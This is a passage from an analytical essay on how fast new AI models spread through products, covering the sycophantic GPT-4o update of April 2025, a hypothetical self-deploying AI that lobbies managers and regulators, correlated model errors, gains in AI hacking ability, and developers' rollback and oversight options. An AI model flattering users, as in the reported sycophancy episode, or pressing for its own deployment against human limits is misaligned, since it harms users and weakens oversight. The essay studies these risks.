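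The impact in the first month depends heavily on m, and 0.6 is a generous value. In the traffic data, a new Claude model sometimes took over most of its predecessor's usage within weeks, but such data can only give an upper bound on m. A product can't deliver a new model's abilities before it has the model, so if 80% of usage has moved after a month, m is at most about 0.8. The actual value also depends on how often people use the new abilities and how often that use changes an outcome. If they use 30% of the new abilities that would help them, and half of that use makes a difference, m is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.12. The impact after a month then drops from 0.10 to under 0.03 with s = 0.15, and from 0.36 to 0.08 with s = 0.6.

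The bound is approximate because requests differ in value. If the firms with the most to gain switch first, 20% of the traffic might account for half of the potential benefit, and m could exceed the share of usage that has moved. A proper bound would weight each request by the value of a better answer, but no gateway records that value.

The formula also describes one jump at a time. Developers now release improved models every month or two, and if each brings a small step, the statistics could rise smoothly even with fast replacement. A visible break would appear only if a jump were unusually large and both s and m were high.

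### Whether AI could deploy itself

So far d has stayed low because people have to design new products, train staff and reorganise firms. In *The real AI deploys itself*, David Scott Krueger (2025) argues that a sufficiently capable AI would do this work too. By "the real AI" he means a later kind of system, at least as good as the best human scientists and able to learn a job as a new employee does. He agrees that friction will matter for AI "for the foreseeable future".

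Krueger's central observation is that expert labour can already remove much of the friction. A firm with enough good consultants, engineers and trainers adopts new technology quickly, but such people are scarce. The real AI would supply as much of this labour as firms wanted. It could learn a job by watching the staff, draw up a plan for the firm and work there for a free trial month. It could also reassure a hesitant manager and lobby against an inconvenient rule. Once a few firms had accepted the offer, their competitors would find it hard to refuse.

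This raises d in the formula. If d reached 0.5 after a year instead of 0.10, the impact with s = 0.15 would be 0.56, close to the earlier result for a reachable share of 0.6. Self-deployment would therefore matter most for the jumps that existing products can't pass on.

OpenAI's practice lends some support to the idea that a lack of skilled labour limits adoption. The company sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere, where they work directly with farmers on recommendations for pesticide use. Narayanan and Kapoor mention this as evidence that developers have started to accept how much hard work adoption takes. Krueger could cite the engineers' work as something a better model might do.

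In *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), Narayanan and Kapoor reject this conclusion. They distinguish an AI's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is what its surroundings let it do. An AI might be able to design excellent medical experiments, for example, but it can't replace a medical researcher unless society allows it to run large trials on people, and a better model doesn't come with that permission. They also argue that firms have good commercial reasons not to let AI act without oversight. They concede that if AI could improve itself without limit, some sudden jumps in its impact might follow, even if it spread slowly.

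The disagreement is about whether people will keep refusing permission when they lose something by refusing. Krueger expects competition to make them give in, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability and regulation to keep them from doing so. Evidence is hard to find, partly because each side's claim is nearly true by definition. An AI that can overcome every obstacle to its use will spread quickly, and no improvement in a model's design can remove an obstacle that is entirely outside the model.

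Early signs conflict. Small firms have no IT department, so they should gain the most from AI that can install itself, but Lichtenberg reports that growth in adoption has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. By contrast, Haltiwanger describes a surge in new business applications in 2025 and 2026, many from people who plan to hire nobody. His working hypothesis is that AI now handles support work that once required staff, such as building a website or answering customers. A new firm has no old organisation to rebuild, and a firm without employees doesn't appear in the Census survey of AI use.

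Another objection to Krueger is that weaker systems will arrive first. An AI that still takes substantial work to integrate, but is cheap and fast enough to be worth it, would spread through large companies and start-ups before anything like the real AI existed. Courts, regulators and workers would get used to it, and people's habits and some laws would change. The more capable system would then cause a smaller shock than if it arrived today.

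This is plausible for laws and habits, but the same adaptation raises s for later models. Suppose the shop lets an agent handle refunds, returns and supplier orders, and after two good years stops checking most of its decisions. The next model that replaces it starts with the same access and trust on its first day.

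## Harms that do not depend on wide adoption

If a shop has stopped checking its AI agent's decisions, the next model's mistakes reach customers as directly as its improvements. Adoption figures are a poor guide to this kind of risk because they are averages. When a quarter of firms use AI in a few functions, the effect on the whole economy may be modest, but a single fault can still reach every product that runs on the same model. A few dozen skilled criminals can also do serious damage with a new ability, even if almost everyone else uses AI for routine tasks such as writing emails.

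### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. GPT-4o was the default model, so users got the new version without doing anything. Its replies were sycophantic, meaning that they were aimed too much at pleasing the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

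The fault came from the last stage of training, in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. OpenAI also thought users' ratings probably increased the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

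Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the updated model's behaviour found little wrong, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But users who enjoy flattery will rate it highly, so the trial relied on much the same preference that had probably helped make the model sycophantic. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. A few expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good results from the tests and the trial, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

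By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and users' complaints that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. All users had the older version by late Tuesday, April 29, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025). The update was therefore in general use for about four days, and the first users had it for five.

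OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Fewer will have used the new version, since some used another model or did not open ChatGPT on those days. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many people the replies harmed. Even if only one user in 100,000 had made a bad decision because of the update, that would be up to 5,000 people.

Both of OpenAI's accounts concern GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and neither mentions the API. A shop that had pinned its support tool to an older version of GPT-4o would have kept that version. A product that used an alias for ChatGPT's current model could have received the update, but the accounts don't establish whether any did. The episode is direct evidence about defaults in OpenAI's own product, but only an analogy for other companies' integrations. But outside developers would have had little reason to look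 for a problem, because OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

### Ten products and one model

Suppose ten companies sell support tools, and each tool answers 1% of questions wrongly. If the tools fail independently, the chance that all ten answer the same question correctly is about 90.4% (0.99 to the tenth power), and there is almost no chance that all ten answer it wrongly (0.01 to the tenth power). If they all pass on the answers of one shared model, all ten answer the same 1% of questions wrongly and the rest correctly.

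| Result | Independent failures | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No tool is wrong | 904,382 questions | 990,000 questions |
| Exactly one tool is wrong | 91,352 | 0 |
| Two to nine tools are wrong | 4,266 | 0 |
| All ten tools are wrong | 0 | 10,000 |
| Wrong answers in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The error rate is the same in both columns, but a shared model makes it harder for customers to get a right answer elsewhere. Someone who gets a wrong answer from one company can ask another, which will probably answer correctly if its tool is independent but will repeat the error if it uses the same model. A firm that uses one tool to check another has the same problem, since both would be wrong on one question in 10,000 if the tools are independent and one in 100 if they share a model.

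Real products fall between these columns, because each has its own prompts, data and tools. If half of each product's failures came from the shared model and half from its own integration, all ten would still fail together on about 5,000 questions.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, harm can occur even without an unexpected shock. The usual worry about such a monoculture is that one shock could cause widespread damage. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. They choose in random order, and each picks the highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank candidates using its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that is available to both firms.

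If both firms use the same algorithm, the one that hires second has to take the second candidate on the list, even if the algorithm overrated that person. If it evaluated candidates independently, it would usually get its own first choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if they both used their less accurate human evaluators.

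This result applies to firms that compete for the same people, so it matters more for hiring tools than for support tools. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there.

An average can still hide what happens to particular people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "systemic failure" for cases in which every system a person deals with fails them, such as when every employer's software rejects the same applicant. The paper divides the observed rate of such failures by the rate expected if the systems failed independently, so a value of 1 means no excess. For two of the support tools with a shared model, the value is 0.01 / 0.0001 = 100.

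Their experiments only partly support the claim that shared components cause shared failures. Sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people more often, but sharing a general-purpose model did so only sometimes, depending on how developers had adapted it to each task. The models were far smaller than today's, and the developers changed or added to the model itself. Most API customers only write a prompt, so it is unclear whether their systems would vary as much.

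### Different models, similar mistakes

A customer who buys models from several companies is still exposed to shared faults if those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them.

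Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of the models' agreement is presumably correct, since a few applicants may suit none of the jobs, but an applicant whom one model underrates is also more likely to be underrated by the others.

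Random guessing is a weak standard of comparison because a question may have one tempting wrong answer that every model chooses, as most students would. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same kind of data, accounting for how hard each question is. Much of the apparent agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the earlier studies.

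Jo and colleagues also found a problem with their correction. When they compared only OpenAI's models, the models did not seem to share errors at all, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The similarity appeared as they added other companies' models. If every available model had the same weakness, this method would have trouble detecting it.

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) addresses part of this dispute with tests of 38 models on ten benchmarks. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou used the other 36 to estimate how tempting the wrong answers were. Most groups of pairs still shared more errors than this predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess was about 0.17 for the pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least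 similar. They measured this similarity by how well a file-compression program could compress the two models' answers together. Similarity in the answers' meaning made almost no difference. The link between writing patterns and shared errors is modest, and it was statistically clear on only four of the ten benchmarks taken separately.

Correlated errors in forecasts are harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. Shared training data may explain some of this. But when something surprising happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction, so the correlation would probably be high even among people working independently.

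These studies indicate that a second company's model is a useful but incomplete safeguard. It will not have every fault of the first, but a firm that assumes the two models' errors are independent will greatly overestimate how much protection the second one adds.

### What a jump in hacking ability adds

Misuse depends even less on average adoption. Suppose 50 criminals already have access to a model and a harness that lets it use a command line. If each attempts 200 break-ins a month and 1% succeed, the group succeeds 100 times a month. If a new model raises the success rate to 5%, they succeed 500 times. They would be only 0.000005% of a billion AI users, so no survey of adoption would detect the change.

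For people like these, the reachable share could be close to 1, since general-purpose agents pass on most new abilities that involve a command line. The harm depends on how much the new model adds to the tools they already have. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic first released only to selected partners. It distinguishes between two abilities an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and turning a known flaw into a working attack.

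The gain in the second ability, building attacks, was large. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test this ability, and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead of the trend. Some sceptics had considered the two models equal, partly because some published comparisons used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

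The gain in finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, after several other AI tools had already examined its code.

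A jump in one of the two abilities could still matter a great deal. If attackers already knew of more flaws than they could exploit, their main limit was building attacks, which is where Mythos Preview improved most. Other obstacles would remain. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks, but the journalist Tom Quinn notes that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, says there is a huge difference between understanding a flaw and carrying out an operation that achieves its goal.

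Criminals also face friction, but less of the kind that the friction argument relies on. They don't need a regulator's clearance, a contract that covers customers' data or a works council's agreement. A hospital has to test a software fix before installing it and find a time when it can restart its machines. Slow deployment can therefore delay defenders more than attackers. Epoch AI concludes that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

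No catastrophe followed the release of GPT-5.5, which is some evidence against the most alarming predictions. It is weaker evidence about Mythos, which was considerably better at building attacks and which Anthropic did not release without safeguards.

### Repairing a model for everyone at once

The central endpoint that spreads a fault also lets the developer stop it. In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to replace a model used by hundreds of millions of people. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do after it discovers a danger in a model that people already use.

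| Type of correction | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| Restrict users | Blocks particular users, or keeps access only for approved ones |
| Limit frequency | Caps the number of requests in an hour or a day |
| Restrict abilities | Filters the replies or reduces how much text the model can take into account at once |
| Restrict uses | Forbids high-stakes applications or limits the model's use of tools |
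| Shut down | Withdraws the model, for a time or for good |

A developer can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises its hourly request limit, and users discover that agents now work well enough to run a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for most customers but exempts pre-approved emergency services and energy firms.

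The developer can also see patterns that its customers can't. If someone spreads an attack over twenty products, each product's owner may notice only a few odd requests, while the developer receives all of them. The developer knows which company sent each request, but often not which of that company's users wrote it. O'Brien and colleagues say that restricting individual users may require firms to check identities and share data.

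AI companies have since done nearly everything listed in the table. OpenAI first changed GPT-4o's instructions and then withdrew the update. According to Kahn, Anthropic received the government's order about Fable 5 at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, 2026, and had switched the model off for everyone by late that evening. Restoring it with a new classifier took 19 days.

None of this works for open-weight models, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude them from their proposals. The criminals in the example could switch to a downloaded model after a provider blocked them, though that model might be weaker.

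### The limits of withdrawal

Withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive the longer it has been in use, because customers come to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues cite two early withdrawals that caused little disruption. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive replies, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up. Few people had built anything on either. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies would hesitate to withdraw a model once it was part of many other products, since a shutdown could break those products, send customers to competitors and, in some industries, lead to deaths.

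Withdrawing a model affects every product that uses it at the same time. If the ten support tools have no other model ready, all ten stop on the same evening. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after only three days on sale. It had given more than 150 additional organisations access to Mythos earlier that month, and they lost it too. Bloomberg Government reported that more than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift its ban, arguing that it had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems.

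Some users also become attached to a model. According to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*, Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the August 2025 protest that brought GPT-4o back, and found that more than a fifth of the users called the model a companion. People who write protest posts are not typical users, but they can make a company reconsider a decision.

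Withdrawing a model also doesn't reverse what people and agents have already done. A user who resigned because ChatGPT praised a bad business idea does not get the job back when OpenAI restores an older model. The shop may recover some mistaken refunds, but a burglar who has copied its customer database keeps the copy. Some alleged harms are far more serious, and if the allegations are true, no rollback could have repaired them. By February 2026, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits claiming that GPT-4o's overly affirming replies had contributed to suicides and mental health crises, according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026). These claims concern the model's behaviour in general, not only the April update, and a lawsuit doesn't establish the cause.

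### The time available for oversight

How long outsiders have to examine a model before it reaches users depends mostly on the route by which it arrives.

| Route | Time between release and first use |
|---|---|
| New default in ChatGPT, as in April 2025 | None for the first users, about a day for the last |
| Alias that follows ChatGPT's model | None, and the developer may learn of the change afterwards |
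| Azure's fastest automatic upgrade | At least two weeks' notice before the new default, then up to two weeks |
| Pinned version | As long as the customer likes, until the old version retires |

A careful customer can use the last two routes to run its own tests, but those tests find only common faults. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply in one conversation out of 100,000. A firm with 110 test questions, like the search company Tursio, has about a 0.1% chance of seeing such a reply. To have a 95% chance, it would need around 300,000 conversations. If a provider handles ten million conversations a day, the model would give about 100 such replies on the first day. The provider may well be the first to notice them, but only after they have reached people.

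The number of harmful conversations is roughly the number per day multiplied by the number of days the provider takes to notice the fault and withdraw the model. At 100 a day, with three days to notice and one to withdraw, the total is 400. If the provider had first given the model to 1% of its users, there would have been four over the same period. But one harmful conversation a day is easy to miss, so the provider would probably take longer to notice. A small trial also fails when it measures the wrong thing, such as whether users like the model. OpenAI's fault in April 2025 was common enough to show up in a trial, but the users in the trial liked the model.

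After that episode, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for stopping a launch, even when its metrics are good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It also planned an optional early phase for user feedback. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The developer's own testers are in the best position to take their time, since nobody outside can use the model until its release, but they work for the company that loses sales while it waits.

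The executive order of June 2026 gives American regulators a voluntary 30-day review. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the total delay may be longer, because the public usually also waits for the developer's trusted partners to finish. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary arrangement could become the basis for stronger federal oversight.

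The order would give officials some warning of the next model like Mythos, but probably would not have warned them about the GPT-4o update. The classified test used to decide which models qualify measures hacking ability, and making a chatbot more flattering would not raise its score. The developer could still send such an update to hundreds of millions of people within a day.
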